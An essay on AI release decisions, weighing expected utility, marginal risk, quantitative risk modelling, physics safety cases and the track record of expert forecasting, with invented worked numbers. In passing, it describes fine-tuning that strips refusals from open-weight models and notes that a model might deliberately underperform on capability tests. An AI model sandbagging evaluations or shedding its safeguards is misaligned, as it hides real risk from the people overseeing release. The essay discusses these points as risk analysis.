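# Weighing uncertain and incommensurable outcomes when deciding whether to release a powerful AI system

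## What has to be decided when a powerful AI system is ready for release?

A release decision settles who may use a newly trained AI system, and on what terms. The developer usually makes it, sometimes within limits that a government sets. The decision is hard when the system is a general-purpose model. One model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan a laboratory experiment, and its user may be a doctor, a student or a criminal. Releasing it can therefore save lives, raise incomes and speed up research, but it can also lead to fraud, a loss of privacy or an attack that kills a great many people. For the worst of these harms, there is no past record from which to calculate a frequency. Decision theory, the study of how to choose among uncertain prospects, has a standard method for such choices, but it requires a probability and a value for every outcome, and both are hard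 to estimate for a powerful AI system.

### The release options

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training has produced, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. Much of the release decision comes down to who gets that copy. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed the possible arrangements on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, access through an API (an interface through which other software sends requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Towards the open end, outsiders can examine a system more thoroughly and its developer has less control over the risks. A decision-maker also has to settle timing, and may decide against any use, so the list of options looks slightly different:

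| Option | Who can use the system | Safeguards the developer keeps | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Anyone, through the developer's servers | Filters, monitoring, rate limits, account bans, updates | Yes, by switching it off, though harm already done remains |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Only what training built into the weights | No |
| Limited release | Chosen users, such as hospitals or security firms | The same as for general release, plus vetting of users | Yes, if the weights stay on the developer's servers |
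| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | All of them, usually with little outside scrutiny | Yes, with the same proviso about harm |
| Delay | Nobody outside the developer, for now | All of them | Yes, though the benefits lost meanwhile do not come back |
| No use at all | Nobody | None needed beyond guarding the weights | Yes, while a copy exists |

Open weights differ from the other options in the last column. A developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but cannot recall them after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists what a developer can do while hosting a model: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses these powers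 over that copy. Websites that distribute models can delete their files, which stops many casual users, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that determined users can still find copies elsewhere. The developer also cannot fix a flaw in every copy. As Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, users don't have to install a patch, and those who want to exploit the flaw have every reason not to.

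Safeguards inside the weights are weak protection, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them, which means training the model a little further on their own examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the social enterprise Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes how a skilled team can strip out the refusals and republish the model, so that an unskilled user only has to download it. Removing hazardous material from the training data holds up better, because fine-tuning cannot easily bring out knowledge that the model never acquired, though a user can still supply the missing information. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites evidence that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident.

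Open weights also bring benefits that hosting does not. Researchers can study the model's internals, a hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, and speakers of a small language can adapt the model without waiting for a company to do it. The choice of release option therefore affects the benefits as well as the risks.

The restricted options also have weaknesses. A limited release stays limited only if the weights do not leak, and Solaiman records that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked twelve days after a hosted first stage. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that the most advanced systems often run inside companies first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases. A developer can also use several options in sequence,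 as Z.AI did when it let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights.

### Expected utility

Expected utility is the standard measure for comparing options whose results are uncertain. To calculate it, one lists the options, the states of the world (the relevant facts outside the chooser's control) and the outcome of each option in each state. Every outcome then gets a probability and a number for how good it is, its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

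EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

Here A is an option, o stands for each possible outcome in turn, P(o | A) is the probability of o if the chooser takes A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The rule is to take the option with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The decision therefore depends on how much better each outcome is than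 the next, as well as on their order. People who agree that a catastrophe is worse than slow medical progress would still need to settle how much worse it is before they could make this calculation.

Releasing an AI system can change the chance of the disaster itself, whereas the walker's umbrella has no effect on the rain. This is why the formula uses the probability of an outcome given the option.

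### A running example

The following case is invented, and so is every number in it. A developer has built a system that helps doctors and drug researchers. General release would save 20,000 lives a year, but each year it would carry a probability p of a disaster that kills 10 million people, say because somebody uses the system to make a pathogen. Limited release to hospitals and laboratories would save 8,000 lives a year at a tenth of that disaster probability. Holding back, here meaning no use at all, scores zero, because the example counts lives gained and lost relative to a world without the system. A life saved counts as plus one and a life lost as minus one. The expected scores per year are then:

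- General release: 20,000 − 10,000,000 × p
- Limited release: 8,000 − 1,000,000 × p
- Holding back: 0

General and limited release are equally good when 20,000 − 10,000,000p = 8,000 − 1,000,000p. This simplifies to 12,000 = 9,000,000p, so p is about 0.13%, or one chance in 750 each year. Limited release is as good as holding back when 8,000 = 1,000,000p, so p is 0.8%, or one chance in 125. General release is therefore best when p is below about 0.13%, limited release when p is between that and 0.8%, and holding back when p is above 0.8%.

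| Yearly disaster probability p | General release | Limited release | Holding back | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | +15,000 | +7,500 | 0 | General release |
| 0.1% | +10,000 | +7,000 | 0 | General release |
| 0.15% | +5,000 | +6,500 | 0 | Limited release |
| 0.3% | −10,000 | +5,000 | 0 | Limited release |
| 1% | −80,000 | −2,000 | 0 | Holding back |

In the row for 0.15%, general release still saves more lives than it loses, as it does up to p = 0.2%, but it is the wrong choice because limited release saves more. A developer who asked only whether the benefits exceed the risks would wrongly choose general release.

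The case for limited release depends on how well the access controls work. Limited release appears in the table only because it cuts the danger by a larger proportion than the benefit. It keeps 40% of the lives saved, so it is the best option for some values of p only if it keeps less than 40% of the disaster probability. If vetting users only halved that probability, limited release would never be best, because general release would be better up to 0.2% and holding back would be better above that.

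Now take two experts, one of whom puts p at 0.1% and the other at 1%. The first should recommend general release and the second should recommend holding back. Each is right, given their estimate, and they need not disagree about the value of anything. Nor are these figures specially chosen. The two break-even points are only a factor of six apart, so whenever the lower of two estimates lies between about 0.013% and 0.8%, a tenfold disagreement leads to different recommendations. Experience would be slow to settle the matter, too. Ten years without a disaster have a probability of about 99% if the first expert is right and about 90% if the second is. (There are rules for choosing with a range of probabilities in place of a single p, but the formula above takes one number.)

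### Marginal risk and the baseline

Scoring "holding back" at zero assumes something about what the world would be like without the system. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what would exist in that world. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing the marginal risk of misuse of open-weight models. The analyst names a threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The paper applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. For example, a language model may give accurate information about pathogens, but this adds little danger if people can find the same information through a web search. That judgement applied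 to the models of early 2024, and a model that can guide somebody through the laboratory work would need a new assessment.

In the running example, suppose that existing tools already create a 0.5% yearly chance of the disaster, and that general release would raise it to 0.55%. The right value for p is the difference, 0.05%, which makes general release the best option. A developer who used the full 0.55% would wrongly choose limited release. Benefits should also be counted as a difference, which is easier to forget. If other systems would save 15,000 of the 20,000 people anyway, general release saves only 5,000 more, which exactly equals the expected deaths at p = 0.05%.

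Which baseline to use depends on the question. If releasing open weights is compared with the world as it is, the added risk includes all the harm the new model makes possible. If it is compared with a hosted release of the same model, the added risk includes only the harm that the developer's lost controls would have prevented, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that those controls work well. Tse and colleagues add that the analyst should measure what a well-resourced user could make an open-weight model do after fine-tuning it.

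Judging each release against the last one can also mislead, because each step looks small while the total risk keeps growing. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the danger to that of a frog in slowly heating water. Ten releases that each add 0.05 percentage points bring the yearly probability to 0.5%. The report proposes fixing a tolerable level of total risk before measuring any increments. The growth in total risk is a decisive objection to a rule of releasing whenever the added risk is small. It has less force against a calculation that weighs each release's added deaths against its added lives, unless the risks multiply one another or the later releases bring little that is new.

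### Three separate difficulties

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no way of trading added benefits against added risks and does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk would solve neither problem. Writing about first trials of gene therapies, Schnarr and Mertz (2022), in *States of Uncertainty, Risk–Benefit Assessment and Early Clinical Research*, separate three questions: what are the possible outcomes, how likely is each, and how should one evaluate them? Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two.

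Even known probabilities can leave a release decision unsettled. Suppose ten years of hospital records establish how often a diagnostic system misreads scans. That rate covers only the errors somebody thought to count. It leaves out doctors' gradual loss of the skill to catch those errors, if nobody listed that as a risk. It also doesn't help decide how many missed tumours to accept in exchange for faster service for everyone.

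Schnarr and Mertz give the example of gene-editing tools that sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place. Researchers understand how such a cut can damage a cell's genes, and they know that it is rare, but they could not say whether it would matter in patients. A complete list of possible harms would not show how likely it is to matter, or settle how much danger a patient should accept for the chance of a cure.

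The running example assumes that the values are known, with one life lost cancelling one life saved. The calculation still needs a value for p, and it includes only one kind of disaster. If general release could also cause a long, deadly power grid failure that nobody had listed, every score for general release in the table would be too high.

The difficulty over values is the easiest to overlook, because it can remain when nothing else is uncertain. Suppose a system is certain to save 8,000 lives a year and end private communication. Even with every outcome known, nobody can weigh the benefit against the harm without deciding how much privacy a life is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an ascetic monk and a happy libertine. There may be no good answer as to whose life contains more good, but assigning utilities forces a comparison. Outcomes are incommensurable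 when neither is better but they are not equally good, because there is no precise exchange rate between the values involved. Ziosi and colleagues suspect something like this in AI risk, where economic losses, physical harm, erosion of trust and violations of rights all bear on one decision. Developers' safety frameworks mostly avoid the issue by judging each risk separately, which leaves it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a release whatever its benefits.

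Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of uncertainty*, separate ordinary uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about which states are possible, what an option would lead to in a given state, and how much an outcome is worth. They conclude that reducing any of the last three to the first, so that everything becomes a question about probabilities, makes the uncertainty more severe. In the running example, the developer could allow for surprises by adding a line to the calculation labelled "anything else". That line would need a probability, for which there is no evidence, and a number of lives, for an event nobody can describe.

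## Can probabilities be given for the effects of something that has never existed?

The expected-utility formula needs a value for p, the yearly chance of the disaster in the running example. An insurer gets such numbers by counting how many houses catch fire, but a system that has never been used has no past disasters to count. A probability can still mean something here, but it describes how strongly a person believes that the event will happen.

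### Degrees of belief

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, used betting to measure how strongly a person believes something. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. Someone who thinks 10p is a fair price, whether buying or selling, believes in rain to a degree of 10%. Someone who would pay 60p for this ticket and 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't rain would spend £1.20 on the pair and get back £1 whatever the weather. To avoid sure losses of this kind, a person's degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability, though beliefs that follow those rules can still be badly wrong.

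Calibration is a test of accuracy that takes all the occasions when a forecaster said "10%" and checks whether the event happened about one time in ten.

Neither test works well on p. Checking forecasts of 0.1% takes thousands of comparable cases, and few people would care about their winnings from a bet on ten million deaths. That leaves indirect evidence, such as the forecaster's record on other questions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) suggest another check in *Probing the Improbable*. If an estimate for a great catastrophe also implies how often smaller ones should occur, one can compare that rate with how often they do. An expert who puts p at 1% should probably expect some failed attempts and small outbreaks first, so a few years without any would count against the estimate.

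### Which cases count as similar?

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, the frequency of an event among similar past cases. Those cases form the reference class, which is hard to choose for a new event because the event belongs to many classes at once.

So far, nobody has killed ten million people with a deliberately made pathogen. Laplace's rule of succession turns such a blank record into an estimate: after n years without an event, the chance for the next year is 1/(n + 2). Here is what it gives for three periods, if one uses the result as p in the running example:

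| Years counted | n | Estimated yearly chance | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the Second World War | 80 | 1.2% | Holding back |
| Since industrialisation began | 250 | 0.4% | Limited release |
| Since the first writing | 5,000 | 0.02% | General release |

The same record supports all three recommendations. Recent decades resemble the present more closely, because people could not engineer microbes in 1800, but they provide less evidence. With so little evidence, the rule's starting assumption (a chance of one half before any data) largely determines the answer. People can argue for one reference class over another, but they can't settle the choice with statistics.

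These base rates describe a world without the system, whereas p is the risk that the release adds. They can help estimate the baseline, but estimating p requires some account of how the system would change what people do.

### Building the number from parts

Risk modellers break a disaster into steps to estimate how likely it is. The method comes from nuclear engineering, where analysts estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of valves, pumps and operators. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapt it to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

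The analyst chooses scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, standard lists of each gave 560 combinations, so the analyst keeps a representative few. The analyst then splits each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at every step, and the damage from a successful attack, and uses incident reports and base rates to estimate each value in a world without AI. As evidence of what a model can do, the analyst picks a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. Experts estimate what each value would be if the attackers had a model that could solve the tasks up to a given difficulty. Multiplying the parts gives the expected damage.

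An invented example shows the arithmetic for a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment:

| | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of producing working malware | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of locking the files before anyone notices | 10% | 10% |
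| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $2 million | $12 million |

No single input more than doubles, yet expected damage grows sixfold. The marginal risk is the difference, $10 million a year. A defence would do the most good at the last 10% in the table, since halving that figure would halve the total.

All these inputs are guesses, and multiplying them into a single figure doesn't show how uncertain they are. If the 40% for malware could be anything from 20% to 80%, the expected damage could be anything from $6 million to $24 million. The experts therefore give a best guess, a low value, a high value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the low and high values. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value for each input from the resulting distributions, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results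 shows how uncertain the final figure is, assuming the model's structure is right.

The first large application was to cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They asked 43 security experts to take part, and nine agreed. Each expert had to give about 50 estimates per round for just one scenario, ransomware against small firms, so the team had a language model play five different experts to produce estimates for all nine scenarios.

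In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the level without AI. Expected damage rose further for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. In some scenarios AI mainly added attacks, and in others it made them more likely to succeed.

The direction of these results is more credible than their size. On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When these estimates are multiplied together, the resulting increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage.

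Several of the method's weaknesses are especially important for a release decision. The simulated spread covers uncertainty about average values but leaves out the extremes, so Murray and colleagues expect it to understate the risk where rare, huge losses dominate, and they recommend modelling those losses separately. In the running example, all of the danger comes from a rare, huge loss. The calculation also assumes that the number of attackers is unrelated to their chance of success, although easier crime should attract more criminals. Finally, every estimate depends on the benchmark scores. If testers failed to uncover everything a model can do, or the model deliberately underperformed, all the scenarios would understate the risk, and averaging them would not correct the error.

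Checking the results against events is difficult too, because the models and the criminals are both changing. One of the ransomware scenarios does imply a rise in attacks per group that security firms should be able to see. A pathogen scenario can't be checked this way because there are hardly any attacks to count.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Suppose a careful analysis puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the risk if the analysis is sound. The full probability is:

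P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

If the chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the risk is 1 in 100 when it does, then the possibility of a flaw contributes 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 10 in a million, to the overall risk. That is ten times the stated figure of 1 in a million, and it brings the total to about 11 in a million.

Whether the correction changes the decision depends on how many people the disaster would kill. With the running example's ten million deaths, it raises the expected deaths from general release from 10 to about 110 a year, and general release remains the best option by a wide margin. If the disaster would instead kill all eight billion people, general release is still the best option at a probability of one in a million, with a score of 20,000 − 8,000 = +12,000. At 11 in a million, general release scores about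 −68,000 and limited release about −800, so the developer should hold back.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, despite strong reasons to be careful. For an AI risk model that multiplies expert guesses, 1 in 10 seems more realistic. If such a model puts p at 0.05%, but p would be 1% were the model flawed, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.145%. This is just enough to change the best option from general to limited release.

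An error in a middling risk estimate could as easily have made it too high as too low, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room below it, so correcting nearly any error would raise it. One objection is that every analysis might be wrong, so allowing for such errors would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nothing suggests dropping the pencil is more dangerous than not dropping it, so these remote possibilities cancel out. Independent analyses also help, because a second argument can hold if the first fails.

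The weak point is P(harm | flawed), the probability of harm if the safety argument is flawed, because there is rarely any evidence for it. A mistake in a safety argument does not create a danger. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* uses the example of a lottery. Someone may have misunderstood the rules, but the mistake is no more likely to favour one ticket-holder than another, so a given ticket-holder's chance of winning stays as small as before. A reasonable value for P(harm | flawed) is therefore the risk one would have assigned without the analysis, which is practically zero for a pencil but considerably higher for a system that can guide someone through making a pathogen.

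### Two cases from physics

Before the Trinity test, the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse and start a reaction that would spread around the world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, credits Emil Konopinski with showing that it could not. Enrico Fermi still jokingly took bets on whether it would happen.

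Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller produced the best-known written version of the analysis in August 1946. They concluded that heated air would always lose energy to radiation faster than the reactions could supply it, even on assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger. But they also called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, takes this as a sign that those in charge of Trinity did not know the test was safe. The inference is a little weaker because the caveat came a year after the test, though the wartime calculations can hardly have been better supported.

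The analysis gave a strong physical reason why one particular reaction would die out, and in 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood confirmed with fuller calculations that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain it. The original analysis did not give a probability, but the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the risk had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis for such a number in the analysis. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number and that it was far too large.

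The correct answer also does not show that weapons physicists could be trusted to one part in a million. In 1954 Los Alamos designers predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Particle colliders raised a similar fear, that a collision might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists had something close to a base rate, because cosmic rays have been causing such collisions for billions of years and the Moon and stars have survived. From this record, one team calculated that running the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State for ten years carried a risk of less than 2 in 100 million, and called this safe.

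Kent multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive, which gives 120 expected deaths, and doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. That figure is an upper limit, and the true risk is zero if current theory is right. A second team initially said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the claim after Kent objected. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory never sought approval again on the basis of the revised analysis.

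After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed another gap in the safety case. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit. The safety case therefore had a serious flaw, as one would expect from the model-error argument, but correcting it revealed no danger.

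The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had several layers. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have left charged black holes trapped inside the Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The case fails only if every layer fails, so it is much stronger than a single long calculation.

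Ord and colleagues still thought the safety case insufficient. If the public would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for such a figure. The published analysis gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

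The collider has since run for years without harm, but, as in the running example, that is weak evidence against a small yearly risk. The reassurance comes from well-tested physics and from stars that have survived similar collisions for billions of years. A developer releasing an AI system has neither a well-tested theory of what the system will do nor a comparable natural record.

### Outcomes that nobody has listed

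A risk model can only include outcomes that somebody has thought of. Decision theorists call the lack of a complete list of possible outcomes "unawareness". Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can largely specify in advance how a system might fail. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this does not hold for general-purpose AI in open-ended use.

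The standard remedy is a catch-all, like the "anything else" line considered earlier. In networks of causes, engineers use a leak term, which stands for every path to the event that the network omits. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero for simplicity, so their totals cover only the paths they included.

Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which keeps the interior warm. If he had included a catch-all, such as a 10% chance that some unknown process was at work, he would have been usefully less confident. But he still would not have known whether the Earth was older or younger than his estimate, or by how much. We can roughly guess a catch-all's probability from how often past lists proved incomplete, but we can't estimate its value from past surprises,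 because the average one is a poor guide to the worst.

Working backwards avoids part of this problem. In the running example at p = 0.05%, general release beats limited release by 7,500 lives a year. If limited release would also cut unlisted harms to a tenth, general release stays ahead unless those harms would cause more than about 8,300 expected deaths a year under general release, equivalent to a 1% chance each year of some 830,000 deaths. It is easier to judge whether that is plausible than to estimate the unlisted harms directly. But the threshold depends heavily on the assumption of a tenth. Nobody can say how well vetting users would prevent a harm that nobody has imagined, and if vetting made no difference, unlisted harms could not affect the choice between these two options.

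*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving an ample buffer for such surprises. That is sensible, but the buffer's size is a decision about how cautious to be and isn't based on any measurement.

### Are the numbers worth having?

The best argument for numbers is that the decision has to be made anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, points out that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is one of the options. A developer who refuses to state p still acts as if it were above or below the break-even points. Numbers also make disagreements easier to find and resolve. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may have estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred without knowing it. If they fill in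 the ransomware table, they may find that they disagree only about the malware step, which can then be tested by experiment.

One objection to giving probabilities is that people often repeat a number without its caveats. Compton's three in a million came from no known calculation, yet people still cite it. The collider teams' upper limits were used to reassure the public. A simulation adds to the problem because its output looks like a measurement even when every input is a guess.

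As a compromise, Wisakanto and colleagues propose placing each risk in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, rather than giving a precise figure. A band claims no more than the evidence supports, and it is often enough to settle the choice. If the risk is between 0.001% and 0.01%, general release is the best option anywhere in that band. But a band from 0.1% to 1%, which spans the two experts' estimates in the running example, leaves all three options open. A more precise figure would settle the choice, but it could only come from expert judgement.

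## How far can expert judgement be trusted here?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting. From the 1980s to 2003, he collected probabilities for thousands of future events, such as a change of government or the outbreak of a war, from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did little better than someone who gives every listed outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that project recent trends forward. The experts were hardly more accurate inside their speciality than outside it. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible did happen. So a developer who hears that a disaster is "practically impossible" shouldn't assume that p is below 0.13%, the point at which limited release overtakes general release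 in the running example.

### When expertise works

Experts in some other fields have very good judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about the value of intuition, agreed that people develop such judgement where the world is regular enough to learn from and where they get long practice with fast, clear feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of such forecasts a year. An anaesthetist sees within minutes how a patient responds to a dose.

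Someone who estimates the yearly chance of a disaster from an AI release gets almost no feedback on the estimate. There have been few such decisions, and each new model differs from the last. Harm may take years to appear, and it may be impossible to trace to one model. If the developer doesn't release the model, nobody finds out what a release would have done, so a correct warning can't be distinguished from a false alarm. Experts do get feedback on narrower questions. A security engineer who predicts whether a model can break into a test network may find out the same afternoon, and deserves more trust on that question than on the yearly chance of a disaster.

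Tetlock's later work identified some people who forecast well. *Superforecasters*, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines them, are mostly people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their accuracy persisted over several years, so it was not just luck. But the tournament's questions were mostly about geopolitics and usually had answers within a year or two.

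### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested how superforecasters and subject experts judged longer-run dangers, and whether they could persuade each other. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and related subjects. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The organisers paid bonuses for both accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

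The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

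Few participants changed their minds, and the experts and superforecasters stayed furthest apart on AI. The format may partly explain this. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and some participants later recalled hasty notes and waiting more than a week for a reply. The experts were also not a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement regard extinction from AI as a leading concern.

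A side experiment on the general public is more worrying for anyone who needs a value for p. When the organisers asked for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. One of the institute's researchers expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities, but the organisers did not test this. In the running example, a change in wording that shifted answers tenfold would change the recommendation.

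### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds almost no difference in overall accuracy between the two groups. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But as in Tetlock's first study, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

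On AI, both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
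| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The forecasters were not simply pessimistic about technology, because both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to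 solve a great open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Some forecasts have instead overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, described a very rapid advance. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer than those OpenAI and Google saw in their own work. So people have tended to underestimate test scores, while projections from those scores can greatly overestimate what AI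 does in practice. In the running example, both the lives saved and the danger depend on what happens in practice.

In the tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose long-run estimates to believe. A real link could have escaped notice, because there were only thirty-eight questions and the participants' scores were close together. But a developer who hears 0.1% from one expert and 1% from another currently can't use their records to choose between them. A good record in one subject also may not carry over to another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that the people who predicted AI's abilities well have a worse record on politics, economics and culture, and that these will increasingly determine how AI turns out. The harm from a release depends on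 the model's abilities, such as whether it can guide someone through making a pathogen, and also on how many people try and how well the authorities respond.

Superforecasters were more surprised than the experts by AI's progress, so they should probably move their risk estimates a little towards the experts'. But most of the disagreement seems to have other causes.

### Why discussion does not settle it

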